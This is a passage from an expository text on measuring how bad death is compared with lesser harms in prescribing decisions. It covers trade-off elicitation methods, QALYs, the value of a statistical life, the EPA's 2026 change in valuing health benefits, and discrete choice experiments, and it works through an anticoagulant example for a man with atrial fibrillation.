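The formula assumes that he values every year equally. Many people care less about distant years, and the years he gives up come at the end. If each year is worth 5% less to him than the one before, 6.4 healthy years are worth about 70% of ten healthy years, not 64%. The formula then overstates the cost of the disability, giving 0.36 of a death instead of about 0.30.

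When the same people answer both questions, the gamble usually makes a health state look less bad than the time trade-off does. The gap varies between studies and between health states, but a tenth of the distance from full health to death is not unusual. If a severe disability is 0.36 times as bad as a death by the time trade-off and 0.26 times as bad by the gamble, a death is 2.8 times as bad as the disability by the first method and 3.8 times by the second. For the man with atrial fibrillation, using the lower figure reduces the harm the drug prevents from 1.915 to 1.765 death-equivalents per 100 patients. The drug causes 1.44, so it prevents more harm than it causes with either method.

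The economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that distorted probabilities and a dread of losses both make the gamble's cost for the health state too low, while the errors in the time trade-off run in both directions and partly cancel. If he is right, the time trade-off is the better guide to a group's average, but its errors may not cancel in an individual patient.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, object that both methods are slow, demand a lot of thought and can give biased answers. Rating scales are much easier. On a "feeling thermometer" that runs from death at 0 to perfect health at 100, a patient marks where severe disability belongs. But Tsalatsanis and colleagues reject simple rating scales because a patient who marks severe disability at 64 has not agreed to give up anything to avoid it.

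### Minor harms and chaining

The standard gamble works badly for a bleed that heals, because the patient has to say what risk of death he would accept to avoid it, and any sensible answer is tiny. An answer of 1 in 10,000 implies that a death is as bad as 10,000 bleeds, while 1 in 100,000 implies 100,000 bleeds. Few people have a feel for the difference between those two risks, yet choosing one over the other changes the cost of a death tenfold.

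The time trade-off has a similar problem. If a patient would give up one day out of ten years to avoid a bleed, death works out to be about 3,650 times as bad as the bleed. If they would give up two days, the ratio halves. Many people would give up nothing, because bargaining over a day seems silly.

Chaining splits the comparison into two steps through a harm of middling severity. Suppose the patient would run a 2% risk of severe disability to avoid a bleed, and a 36% risk of death to avoid severe disability. Then

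cost of a bleed = 0.02 × 0.36 × cost of a death = 0.0072 × cost of a death,

and a death is as bad as about 139 bleeds. Asked directly, he would have had to say that he would run a 0.72% risk of death. Both of the risks he actually thought about were larger than that.

Carthy and colleagues used a chain of this kind in the late 1990s to value the prevention of deaths on British roads. Their research group had found that the amount people said they would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying on the road barely rose when the cut was larger. So Carthy and colleagues instead asked what people would pay for a quick and complete cure for a non-fatal injury, and what sum would compensate them for having it. From the answers they estimated the monetary value of avoiding the injury. They then used a version of the standard gamble to compare the injury with death. With invented figures, if avoiding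 the injury is worth £5,000 and people would run a 0.5% risk of death to escape it, preventing a death is worth £5,000 / 0.005, or £1 million.

Chaining multiplies errors. If a patient overstates both acceptable risks by half, the final cost of a bleed is 2.25 times what it should be. Researchers comparing chained gambles with direct ones have often found that the answers disagree, even though they should be equal under expected utility theory. A cautious interviewer would try two intermediate harms and compare the results.

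### Raising the risks of a real treatment

Patients may find it easier to think about a drug they might really take than about a magical cure. In a probability trade-off, the interviewer describes two real treatments, keeps the benefit of one fixed and raises its risk until the patient switches to the other.

Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2008), in *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, set out a procedure for comparing the anticoagulant warfarin with aspirin, which prevents fewer strokes but causes fewer bleeds. The interviewer shows the patient pictures of outcomes for 100 patients over two years. On aspirin, eight have a stroke and two have a severe bleed, while on warfarin five have a stroke. She then varies the number of extra bleeds on warfarin, starting at random with either none or 17. If the patient would take warfarin even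 with 17 extra bleeds, she raises the number to 38, and if he still would, she asks for the most he would accept. Alternating between high and low numbers, which the researchers call "ping-ponging", stops the starting number from biasing his answer towards it.

If he switches to aspirin at x extra bleeds, three strokes are as bad as x bleeds, so a stroke is x/3 times as bad as a bleed. However, warfarin also requires regular blood tests, and a patient who dislikes them will switch at fewer extra bleeds. Unless the researcher allows for the tests, the formula understates how bad he thinks strokes are.

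An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared warfarin with no treatment. Patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra bleeds in return for eight fewer strokes per 100 patients, while physicians would accept only 10.3. These averages imply that patients considered a stroke 2.2 times as bad as a bleed, and physicians 1.3 times. The most common answer among patients was 22, the highest number they could choose, so their true average was probably higher than 17.4.

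Physicians may worry more about bleeds because they see the bleeds they cause but not the strokes they prevent. But Alonso-Coello and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not mention the risk of dying from a bleed or a stroke. Physicians may have drawn on their own knowledge of that risk, while patients relied only on the description. If so, the two groups were valuing different things, and their values may differ less than their answers did. The new procedure gives everyone the same description and randomly assigns physicians to answer either as patients or as doctors making a recommendation.

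The same method gives the cost of a death directly if the interviewer varies the risk of a fatal side effect. Suppose a drug prevents three severe disabilities per 100 patients, and a patient would take it only if it caused no more than one extra death per 100. For him, a severe disability is a third as bad as a death.

### The Bleeding Ratio

The Bleeding Ratio is a much quicker question about the same trade-off. A doctor explains what a major stroke and a major bleed are like, hands the patient a card with the numbers 0 to 12, and asks for the largest number of major bleeds he would accept to prevent one major stroke. She then checks whether he could tolerate one more, or would prefer one fewer, and records his final answer.

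In *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* (2023), Rusin, Konieczyńska and colleagues put this question to 173 patients with atrial fibrillation at a Polish clinic. They lost touch with six and analysed the other 167. The median answer was 4, and the middle half of patients answered between 2 and 5. An earlier Canadian study found a mean of 4.4.

An answer of 4 means that a stroke is at least four but less than five times as bad as a bleed. To get the cost of a death from this, we also need to know how bad a stroke is compared with a death. If we count a major stroke as a severide disability, which is 0.36 times as bad as a death, then a major bleed is between 0.072 and 0.09 times as bad as a death, and a death is as bad as 11 to 14 major bleeds. These figures are approximate because the descriptions in the Polish study included death as a possible result of both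 strokes and bleeds.

The answer can still guide the decision for the man with atrial fibrillation. The doctor should withhold the drug if each of the eight extra events is worse than 0.239 of a death. If the doctor treats all eight as major bleeds, an answer of 2 or more favours giving the drug and an answer of 0 favours withholding it. An answer of 1 could mean that a bleed is either more or less bad than 0.239 of a death, so the doctor would have to ask a more precise question.

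Rusin and colleagues then followed the patients for a median of 51 months. Of the 82 who had answered below 4, 13 (15.9%) died, compared with 5 (5.9%) of the other 85. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from no difference to an almost eightfold higher risk. Answers did not predict bleeding. Patients who admitted to skipping doses or interrupting treatment had a median answer of 2, compared with 5 for those who took the drug as prescribed.

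The researchers suggest that fear of bleeding leads people to take their drug less reliably, and that education could make them more willing to accept bleeds and perhaps help them live longer. Another explanation is that older, frailer patients were both more afraid of bleeding and more likely to die. Patients who gave low answers did tend to have higher scores for bleeding risk. After the researchers adjusted for age and some other illnesses, a lower answer still predicted the combined outcome of stroke or death, but only just. Education is useful when it corrects a patient's false beliefs about how often the drug causes bleeds. But if he knows the risks and minds bleeding more than most people do, his low answer is the preference the doctor was trying to find.

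### Choosing between groups of people

The methods so far ask people about their own health. In a person trade-off, the respondent acts as a planner who can fund only one of two programmes. One prevents 100 deaths, and the other prevents n people from becoming severely disabled. The interviewer raises n until the respondent thinks the programmes are equally good. If n is then 278, the respondent considers a death 2.78 times as bad as a severe disability, which again gives severe disability a weight of 0.36.

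This question suits a clinic writing a rule for many patients, but it again raises the objections to adding up harms to different people. A respondent who would run a real risk of death to escape a migraine may still refuse to let anyone die to cure other people's migraines. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues found that people gave much more weight to saving lives when they chose between groups of patients than when they answered questions about individual health states. Part of this gap may come from concern for the worst off, which questions about one's own health leave out.

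Researchers used the method to produce weights for the first Global Burden of Disease study, published in 1996. One of their questions compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of disabled people. Critics objected that anyone who gave unequal numbers for the two groups was saying that disabled lives are less worth saving. Comparing a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents disabilities avoids that implication, because everyone in both programmes starts out healthy.

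### Scales for regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues propose asking the doctor about mistakes. On a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most she could feel), she rates how much she would regret failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need. On a second scale, she rates how much she would regret giving one that he turned out not to need. If she answers 60 and 30, the cost ratio is 2, and

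treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + 60/30) = 33%.

The threshold falls towards zero as the second rating does, so if she would feel no regret at all about needless treatment, she should treat everyone. The paper gives a threshold of 100% for this case, which must be a slip.

To get the cost of a death from these two ratings, we have to work backwards from the risks. For the man with the ambiguous heart tracing, the drug causes eight non-disabling events per 100 patients whether or not he has atrial fibrillation, and prevents 1.915 deaths' worth of harm only if he does (with the disabilities kept at their usual fractions of a death). A cost ratio of 2 then means:

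(1.915 × cost of a death) − (8 × cost of an event) = 2 × (8 × cost of an event).

A death is therefore as bad as 24 / 1.915, or about 12.5, non-disabling events. The calculation is right only if the doctor had those risks in mind when she rated her regret. If she thought the drug prevents twice as much harm as it does, our estimate of the cost of a death would be double what it should be.

The scales are also coarse. A doctor who rates a fatal omission at 100 may not want to rate a needless treatment below 5, which caps the ratio at 20. Tsalatsanis and colleagues accept that a single overall impression combines many outcomes, but they think this is more realistic than trading off every outcome against every other. The scales are a reasonable way to find a doctor's threshold for one drug, but her answers would not transfer to another drug with different risks.

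### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists often combine these answers into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and being dead counts as 0. A year in a worse state counts as a fraction, usually taken from time trade-offs or standard gambles. If severe disability has a cost of 0.36, a year with it is worth 0.64 QALYs. The cost of a death is the number of QALYs the person would otherwise have had.

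The cost of a death depends on who dies. If a bleed halves a person's quality of life for one month and then heals, the person loses 0.5 × 1/12, or about 0.042 QALYs.

| Patient | QALYs lost by dying | Bleeds as bad as the death |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 34, with 50 healthy years ahead | 50 | 1,200 |
| Aged 74, with 10 healthy years ahead | 10 | 240 |
| Aged 74, with 10 years ahead, severely disabled | 6.4 | 154 |
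| Aged 94, with 2 healthy years ahead | 2 | 48 |

The patient's age matters when comparing death with a bleed, because the bleed is brief. A permanent disability lasts for the rest of the patient's life, so it is 0.36 times as bad as death whether the patient is 34 or 94.

If the man with atrial fibrillation has ten healthy years ahead of him, his death is as bad as 240 bleeds. The survey's weights equate it to 5.6 non-disabling events. Some of this gap is because the survey's category covers more than bleeds. The calculation behind the 240 figure also leaves out the fear of another bleed, which may last much longer than the bleed itself. Both figures are above 4.2, so both favour the drug, but for a patient with less to gain they could easily lead to different choices.

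The main ethical objection to QALYs comes from the third row of the table. When deaths are measured in QALYs, the death of a disabled person counts as less bad than the death of a healthy person of the same age, even if the disabled person values his life just as much. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what to cover. The objection has less force when a doctor uses QALYs to choose between two treatments for one patient. But a low baseline quality of life can still affect that patient's treatment, because the less his remaining years count, the more a bleed counts against the drug that would protect them.

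### The value of a statistical life

Regulators usually measure the cost of a death in money. Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $117 to remove it. Together they would pay $11.7 million, and on average one of them would be saved. The value of a statistical life is this total:

value of a statistical life = payment per person / reduction in risk = $117 / 0.00001 = $11.7 million.

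The $11.7 million figure describes how the 100,000 people trade money against very small risks. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics research institute Resources for the Future, stresses that it is not the value of a human life. None of these people has agreed to die for that amount, and it would be wrong to apply the figure to someone facing a 50% risk.

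Economists get the payments either from surveys or from behaviour, such as how much extra people pay for a safer car. Survey answers may not rise in proportion to the risk. If people would still pay only $117 to remove a risk twice as large, the value of a statistical life halves to $5.85 million, even though their view of death hasn't changed. Payments from either source also depend on what people can afford.

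To use the figure in prescribing, we need a lesser harm valued in money in the same way, so that we can divide one value by the other. The European Union's rail agency published fallback values for 2016 that average about €3.27 million for a death, €499,000 for a serious injury and €39,000 for a slight one. By these values, a death is as bad as 6.6 serious injuries or 85 slight ones. A death is valued nearly four times as highly in Luxembourg as in Bulgaria, yet the ratio of a death to a serious injury is 6.5 in one country and 7.1 in the other. Tables like this often set the value of an injury as a fixed share of the value of a death, so the similar ratios may be poor evidence of what Bulgarians and Luxembourgers think.

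Unlike QALYs, a single value of a statistical life counts every death equally. Departures from this have been unpopular. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) abandoned an alternative calculation that valued the deaths of people over 70 at 37% less, after opponents protested against what they called a "senior death discount".

### When a regulator stops pricing deaths

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule on new combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate power (EPA, 2026). The analysis estimates that the rule will save industry between $34 million and $87 million, in present value, by 2032. It also estimates that the rule will raise emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by 41 to 88 tons in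 2027 and lower them by 15 to 296 tons by 2032, but it does not convert these tons into deaths or money.

The EPA's main reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often used an average benefit per ton of pollution cut, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released far away. It had also published single best estimates where it now thinks it should have given only ranges or emissions figures. It considers health effects more uncertain where the air already meets national standards. The agency said it would seek peer review of any new methods and return to money values once it was confident in its models.

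Some of these doubts concern how many people the pollution kills, and others concern how bad a death is. The EPA mixes the two when it lists the valuation of deaths as an example of "epidemiological uncertainty". Better epidemiology could settle how many deaths a ton causes, but not how much a death should count. Uncertainty about that value doesn't justify leaving out the number of deaths. Suppose a weaker standard saves industry $50 million and causes five extra deaths. Readers need the estimate of deaths to work out that the weaker standard is worthwhile only if a death counts for less than $10 million, which they can then judge for themselves.

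Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, with the support of its scientific reviewers. It adds that the agency still states the costs to industry in dollars, though those are uncertain too. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could give a range. The law professor Richard Revesz warned in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

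An EPA spokesperson told Hirji that declining to price the effects on health did not mean ignoring them. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* offers a better defence. The Clean Air Act largely requires the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars, and the requirement to compare them comes mainly from executive orders. So the change doesn't by itself determine how strict a standard must be, but it makes a weak standard easier to defend in public because only industry's savings appear in dollars.

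The EPA has since extended the practice. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reported in June that the agency also put no money value on health when it repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. By then, environmental groups and a coalition of states had challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court. An August opinion piece, Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), lists further examples in rules on vehicles and wood products. It also complains that the EPA no longer estimates the number of lives saved, despite its administrator's promise to keep considering them.

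Outside researchers have made some of the missing estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* predicts that several finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant rules would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rules alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings the EPA expects. If the predicted number of deaths is right, the losses would exceed the savings even if each death were valued at half as much.

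## Inferring the cost from choices between treatments

Most people find it hard to name the risk of death, the number of years or the sum of money they would trade to avoid a bleed. A discrete choice experiment is a survey that gives them an easier task, choosing repeatedly between treatments that differ in several features. Researchers then estimate from the pattern of choices how much each feature mattered to them, so nobody has to say how many bleeds are as bad as a death. Wang and colleagues used this method to get the weights applied so far to the man with atrial fibrillation.

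### Building the survey

Researchers first choose which features of the treatments to describe, and they keep the list short because respondents must consider them all at once. Wang and colleagues reviewed published studies, consulted clinical experts and interviewed 15 patients who thought aloud while answering a draft survey. They chose six features: the risks of death, severe disability, mild or moderate disability and non-disabling events, whether patients must take the drug with food, and how often they must take it. They had also planned to include price but dropped it because insurance covers most of it in Taiwan and South Korea, and prices in China varied too much to show realistic figures.

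The four risks describe how badly an event affects the patient, not whether a clot or a bleed caused it. Patients found this easier to follow than a list of medical events. But a disabling stroke and a disabling bleed count as the same outcome, so the answers can't show whether patients mind a bleed caused by their drug more than an equally severe stroke that the drug failed to prevent.

Each feature then needs a set of levels, the values it can take in the survey. Wang and colleagues based theirs on trials of anticoagulants. They feared that respondents would ignore very small risks of death and disability, so they converted annual risks into three-year risks, assuming a constant rate. For example, annual death rates of 0.77% and 0.90% become about 2.3% and 2.7% over three years, and the gap between them grows from 0.13 to about 0.4 percentage points. Larger numbers are easier to weigh,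 but if people react more to the size of a number than to its meaning, the inferred cost of a death will depend partly on the period the researchers chose.

Even a short list of features allows far too many combinations to ask about. Four risks with four levels each, and the other two features with two levels each, would give 1,024 possible treatments and more than 500,000 possible pairs. Wang and colleagues used software to find 36 pairs from which they could estimate the weights precisely. Each participant saw 12 of these pairs and, for each pair, chose one of the two treatments or no treatment. The risks of going untreated came from patients on placebo in trials.

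After the first 40 participants answered, the researchers changed the design so that the highest and lowest risks of death never appeared in the same task. Almost everyone would choose the lowest risk over the highest, whatever the treatments' other features, so researchers would learn little from such a task about how people trade the risk of death against those features. The change made each answer more informative, but it removed the tasks in which the risk of death would have mattered most.

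### From choices to weights

Economists analyse the answers with a random utility model. Each treatment has a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the person choosing, and the person picks the treatment with the highest utility. Part of the utility, V, is a weighted sum of the features in the survey:

V = −(weight of death × risk of death) − (weight of severe disability × risk of severe disability) − …

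The rest is a random term. It stands for everything the researchers can't see, such as a memory of a relative's stroke or a lapse of attention. If the random terms follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the chance that someone picks treatment A over treatment B is given by the logit formula:

probability of choosing A = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Here e is about 2.718. A third option, such as no treatment, adds a term of its own below the line.

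Suppose a death weighs 0.50 per percentage point of risk and a non-disabling event weighs 0.09. These weights are invented, but their ratio matches the survey's. A participant sees two treatments that differ only in these risks:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death over three years | 3% | 5% |
| Risk of a non-disabling event | 30% | 20% |

V is −1.5 − 2.7 = −4.2 for A and −2.5 − 1.8 = −4.3 for B. The difference of 0.1 gives A a 52.5% chance of being chosen. If B's risk of a non-disabling event were 10% instead of 20%, A's chance would fall to 31%.

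The researchers have to work in the other direction. They know what people chose, and a computer searches for the weights that make those choices most probable. The ratio of two weights is then the rate of exchange between the two outcomes:

cost of a non-disabling event / cost of a death = 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.18.

Only the ratio of the weights carries over to a prescribing decision. If participants answered more carelessly, the random term would matter more and all the weights would shrink. Halving both weights lowers A's chance in the table from 52.5% to 51.2% but leaves the ratio at 0.18.

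The formula also predicts how many people will choose a treatment, which is different from whether they should. The drug for the man with atrial fibrillation has a lower expected loss than no drug, but with these weights, the formula predicts that only 56% of patients offered the same choice would take it. The other 44% may have reasons that the survey left out, weigh the outcomes differently, or make a mistake.

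Wang and colleagues used a version called the mixed logit model, which lets the weights vary from person to person and estimates their average and spread. The spread matters when people disagree about a feature. If half the participants like taking a tablet with food and half dislike it, the average weight is close to zero even though everyone has a preference. Participants in this survey differed more over food and dosing than over death and disability.

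### What the patients in East Asia chose

Between January and March 2023, 307 people with atrial fibrillation completed the survey: 155 in China, 76 in Taiwan and 76 in South Korea. The table shows the change in the risk of death that they valued the same as a 1-percentage-point change in each of the other risks.

| Outcome | Equivalent change in risk of death | 95% interval | Number as bad as one death |
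|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disability | 0.36 points | 0.24 to 0.48 | 2.8 |
| Mild or moderate disability | 0.25 points | 0.14 to 0.37 | 4.0 |
| Non-disabling event | 0.18 points | 0.14 to 0.22 | 5.6 |

Wang and colleagues write that reducing the risk of death is worth twice as much as the same reduction in the risk of severe disability, and three times as much as the same reduction in the risk of mild or moderate disability. But their own rates of exchange give 2.8 and 4. The discrepancy doesn't affect the man's prescription. If severe disability counted as half a death and mild or moderate disability as a third, the drug would prevent 2.25 death-equivalents per 100 patients instead of 1.915, which is still more than the 1.44 it would cause.

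The researchers then combined the weights with clinical data to compare two drugs, one resembling the anticoagulant edoxaban and the other resembling its competitor rivaroxaban. They predicted that 71% of patients would prefer the drug resembling edoxaban. Daiichi Sankyo, which makes edoxaban, paid for the study and employed four of its ten authors. According to the article, the funding did not influence the design or analysis.

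The edoxaban-like drug had lower rates of all four harms in the clinical data, so any sensible weights would have favoured it. The weights affect only the size of its advantage. With the survey's weights, over half of that advantage comes from fewer non-disabling events and about a tenth from fewer deaths. A reader who doubts the comparison would therefore do better to examine the clinical data before the preferences.

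### Warning signs in the answers

Wang and colleagues built checks into the survey. In one task, two treatments had the same dosing but one had better outcomes, and 87% of participants chose the better one. The other 13% may have misread the task or clicked at random. Someone who guesses has an even chance of passing, so if all the failures came from guessing, about as many guessers passed, and about a quarter of the sample was guessing.

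Another check repeated an earlier task, and 71% of participants gave the same answer both times. Even a careful person may change his mind when two treatments are almost equally good, so the 29% who switched were not necessarily careless. Under the logit model, someone with an 82% chance of choosing A each time gives the same answer twice only about 70% of the time.

The speed of the answers is a more serious concern. Participants had 15 tasks, counting the practice task and the two checks, and 86% finished within five minutes. They therefore had at most 20 seconds per task, on average, to compare two treatments on six features and consider refusing both. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis to avoid selecting a convenient sample. Purely random answers would mostly shrink all the weights by a similar proportion, but shortcuts such as looking at only two features could distort the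 ratios between them.

The participants also differed from the man in the example. Their average age was 48 and the oldest was 72, while he is 74. Almost three-quarters worked full time, and about two-thirds had been to college. They reported their own diagnoses, and the researchers recruited them through patient groups, online panels, doctors and social media. Participants aged 56 or over cared more about reducing the risk of death than younger ones did, which suggests that 5.6 non-disabling events is too low for a man of his age. But participants with other illnesses cared less about the risk of death than those without.

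### Whether a death is worth only 5.6 bleeds

The ratio of 5.6 is easier to believe if participants pictured a non-disabling heart attack rather than a minor bleed, but it is still far below the 240 bleeds calculated using quality-adjusted life years.

Other choice experiments have produced ratios at least as low. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022) reanalyses a survey in which 419 people chose between devices for heart failure. By the survey's weights, a death within 30 days is only about twice as bad as a severe internal bleed. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* (Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Among those willing to trade, a death was about four times as bad as a ten-day hospital stay followed by two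 months of lingering symptoms.

The risk ranges the researchers showed may explain part of this. The next table gives the ratios calculated from the published weights, first across the whole range of each risk and then per percentage point.

| | Heart failure | Myeloma |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of death shown | 1% to 10% | 0% to 10% |
| Risks of the lesser harm shown | 1% to 10% | 0% to 20% |
| Utility lost over the whole range, death / lesser harm | 7.29 / 3.61 = 2.0 | 2.33 / 1.15 = 2.0 |
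| Ratio per percentage point | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In both surveys, going from the lowest to the highest risk of death mattered twice as much as going from the lowest to the highest risk of the lesser harm. The ratio per percentage point is larger for myeloma only because the lesser harm had a range twice as wide. This would happen if respondents ignored the percentages and sorted each risk into "low", "medium" and "high". The inferred cost of a death would then depend on the levels the researchers chose. Two surveys aren't enough to show that respondents did this, since a long hospital stay may really be half as bad as a severe internal bleed.

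The ranges also limit how large a ratio the survey can detect. Suppose the risks of death in a task always differ by at least 1 percentage point, and the risks of a non-disabling event by at most 40. Someone who thinks a death is as bad as 240 such events will then give the same answers as someone who thinks it is as bad as 10,000, because both will always choose the lower risk of death. Wang and colleagues found that 95% of their participants made trade-offs, which suggests that few held views like these, although a participant who clicks at random would also appear to make trade-offs.

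Some rates of exchange are too implausible to take literally. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Najafzadeh and colleagues, in which people with a history of cardiovascular disease would accept a 2.8-point higher risk of stroke, or a 3.4-point higher risk of death from a stroke or heart attack, to lower their risk of a fatal bleed by 1 point. These rates imply that a stroke is worse than a death from stroke or heart attack, which hardly anyone can have meant.

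Setting the cost of a death too low would not change the man's prescription, but it could make a drug that relieves a lesser harm and kills a few patients look acceptable when it is not.

### Maximum acceptable risk

Regulators and doctors often want to know how much risk patients would tolerate for a particular benefit. The maximum acceptable risk is the largest added risk that respondents would accept for a stated benefit. If each percentage point of the risk has the same weight,

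maximum acceptable risk = utility gained from the benefit / utility lost per percentage point of risk.

For the man with atrial fibrillation, the benefit is 1.915 death-equivalents per 100 patients, and each extra non-disabling event counts as 0.18 death-equivalents. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore 1.915 / 0.18, or 10.6 extra events per 100 patients. The drug causes eight, so its risk is acceptable.

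The answer depends heavily on how ill the patient already is. In the heart failure survey, respondents would accept up to 9.7 percentage points of added risk of death within 30 days to move from the worst of four classes of symptoms to the second worst. To move from the second worst class to the next, they would accept only 2.0 points, or instead 3.7 points of added risk of a severe bleed.

Patients would accept a device that adds 2.0 points to the risk of death or one that adds 3.7 points to the risk of bleeding, but not one that adds both. Fairchild and colleagues point out that each figure applies only if the other risk doesn't change, because each increase uses up the whole benefit. Accepting both would require twice the benefit. They propose calculating which combinations of risks patients would accept together, and call the result a simultaneous maximum acceptable risk threshold.

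With constant weights, harms can be added up and subtracted from the benefit. Suppose researchers discover that the man's anticoagulant occasionally causes fatal liver failure, which his figures had not included. If the drug had no other harms, his benefit of 1.915 death-equivalents could offset an added 1.915% risk of death. But the eight non-disabling events already offset 1.44 of that benefit, so the remainder can offset an added risk of only 0.475%.

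The arithmetic is less simple when the first percentage point of a risk matters more or less than the tenth. Fairchild and colleagues illustrate this with two invented side effects, equally bad, and a benefit worth 5 units of utility:

- If every point of risk costs 0.5 units, patients will accept a 5% risk of both side effects together, but not 7.5% of both.
- If the first few points cost the most, patients may refuse even a 3.5% risk of both, although they would accept 3.5% of either one alone.
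- If the first few points cost the least, patients may accept 7.5% of both.

People who dread any risk of death, however small, fit the middle case. For them, the separate limits make a drug with several small risks of death look much more acceptable than it is.

### Patients who will not trade

Sutphin and colleagues studied what risks patients would accept for a longer time without cancer. CAR-T therapy uses a patient's own immune cells, altered in a laboratory to attack the cancer. It can cause dangerous complications in the first months but may spare patients years of maintenance drugs. The researchers wrote to 1,139 people on a Duke University cancer registry and analysed 176 completed surveys. Janssen, which sells a CAR-T therapy for myeloma, funded the work.

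Each patient answered eight questions about what would be best for an imaginary friend with a new diagnosis. Most of the patients had already had treatment, so asking about a friend gave them all the same starting point. In the questions, the risk of death from treatment within three months was 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%. The researchers set the top two levels above any rate reported for early treatment to find the highest risk patients would accept.

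The main result is that patients would accept up to an 8% risk of death from treatment in exchange for two more years without a relapse. This limit can be calculated from the published weights. Moving from three relapse-free years to five, with minor limits on daily activities, adds 1.86 units of utility. Raising the risk of death from 0% to 5% lowers utility by 0.94, which leaves a gain of 0.92. Each further percentage point lowers utility by 0.28, so the remaining 0.92 offsets about 3.3 more points, for a total of 8.3%. The limit falls to 8.0% (95% interval 6.1% to 9.9%) if the treatment also carries a 5% risk of a long hospital stay, and to 3.6% if that risk is 20%.

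This 8% limit is an average for the 65% of the sample whom the model classed as willing to trade. Another 28% chose on the risk of death alone, so no number of relapse-free years would persuade them to accept a higher risk. The remaining 7% gave answers that revealed nothing about their preferences. If about half of those willing to trade have a higher limit and half a lower one, only about a third of the whole sample would accept an 8% risk of death.

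The share of traders also depends on the statistical model. When Sutphin and colleagues used a model that sorted patients into two groups without restrictions, 53% fell into a group for whom only the risk of death clearly mattered, which left 47% as traders. When the researchers instead specified three groups in advance, the share of traders rose to 65%. In the raw answers, about half the patients chose the lower risk of death in at least six of the eight questions, but only ten patients did so in all eight.

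Older patients without a four-year degree were more likely to choose on the risk of death alone. Sutphin and colleagues suggest that younger patients may have more to gain from extra years without cancer, and that some less educated patients may have simplified a difficult task. If the first explanation is right, avoiding death matters most to these patients and a doctor should respect that, but if the second is right, a patient might accept some risk of death after a proper conversation. Someone has to ask patients for their reasons, because their choices are the same under both explanations.

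### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers such surveys when it reviews medical devices. A preference survey published in 2015 informed its review of the first new obesity device in almost a decade. In March 2026 the agency announced final guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, which replaces its 2016 guidance and extends the scope from approval decisions to every stage of a device's life. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can choose whether to submit preference data.

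When companies survey patients about their preferences, trained staff should administer the survey, or else participants should complete a tutorial and a quiz before they answer, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026). In a training talk on the guidance, Gebben, a health economist at the FDA, adds that companies should submit a statistical analysis plan and explain how their sample reflects the patients who would use the device.

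The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries, endorsed a draft guideline called E22 on 19 November 2025. The final version is expected in 2027, according to ISPOR's *ICH E22*, a conference listing from a society for health economists.

FDA's draft *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* recommends a sample that represents the patients who would take the drug, and risk levels that cover those expected in clinical trials. It advises against extrapolating beyond the levels shown to respondents. Sutphin and colleagues did so when they reported a 30% acceptable risk of a hospital stay from a survey that stopped at 20%. The draft also warns that respondents may treat percentages as just low, medium or high, and it suggests recording how long they take to answer. Researchers who remove suspect answers should also report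 the results with those answers included.

It is still unclear whether a regulator can use a survey from another part of the world. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that European groups have asked how to adapt results from one region to another. Results can differ greatly between regions. In a 2015 study that Wang and colleagues cite, American patients would accept 6.3 points of added risk of a non-major bleed to lower their risk of a disabling stroke by 1 point, while Japanese patients would accept 2.2 points.

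The draft leaves each region to decide whether preference results belong on a drug's label. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical industry urges ICH to expand E22 guideline to cover caregiver input* reports another criticism, from the industry group BIO, that the evidence may then reach regulators but never the doctors who prescribe the drug.

The draft's list of problems that researchers should look for includes consistently ignoring some features of a treatment. Patients who choose based on the risk of death alone do this, whether from conviction or to save effort. But according to the draft, most quality checks can't show by themselves which answers to remove.

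## Comparing whole decision rules and choosing the next question

Choice experiments describe the risks to one patient, and people struggle to weigh a risk of death that is a small fraction of a percent. In metric elicitation, an expert instead sees how the same 10,000 patients would fare under two decision rules and picks the rule she prefers. Researchers use a series of these choices to work out how bad she thinks one kind of mistake is compared with the other.

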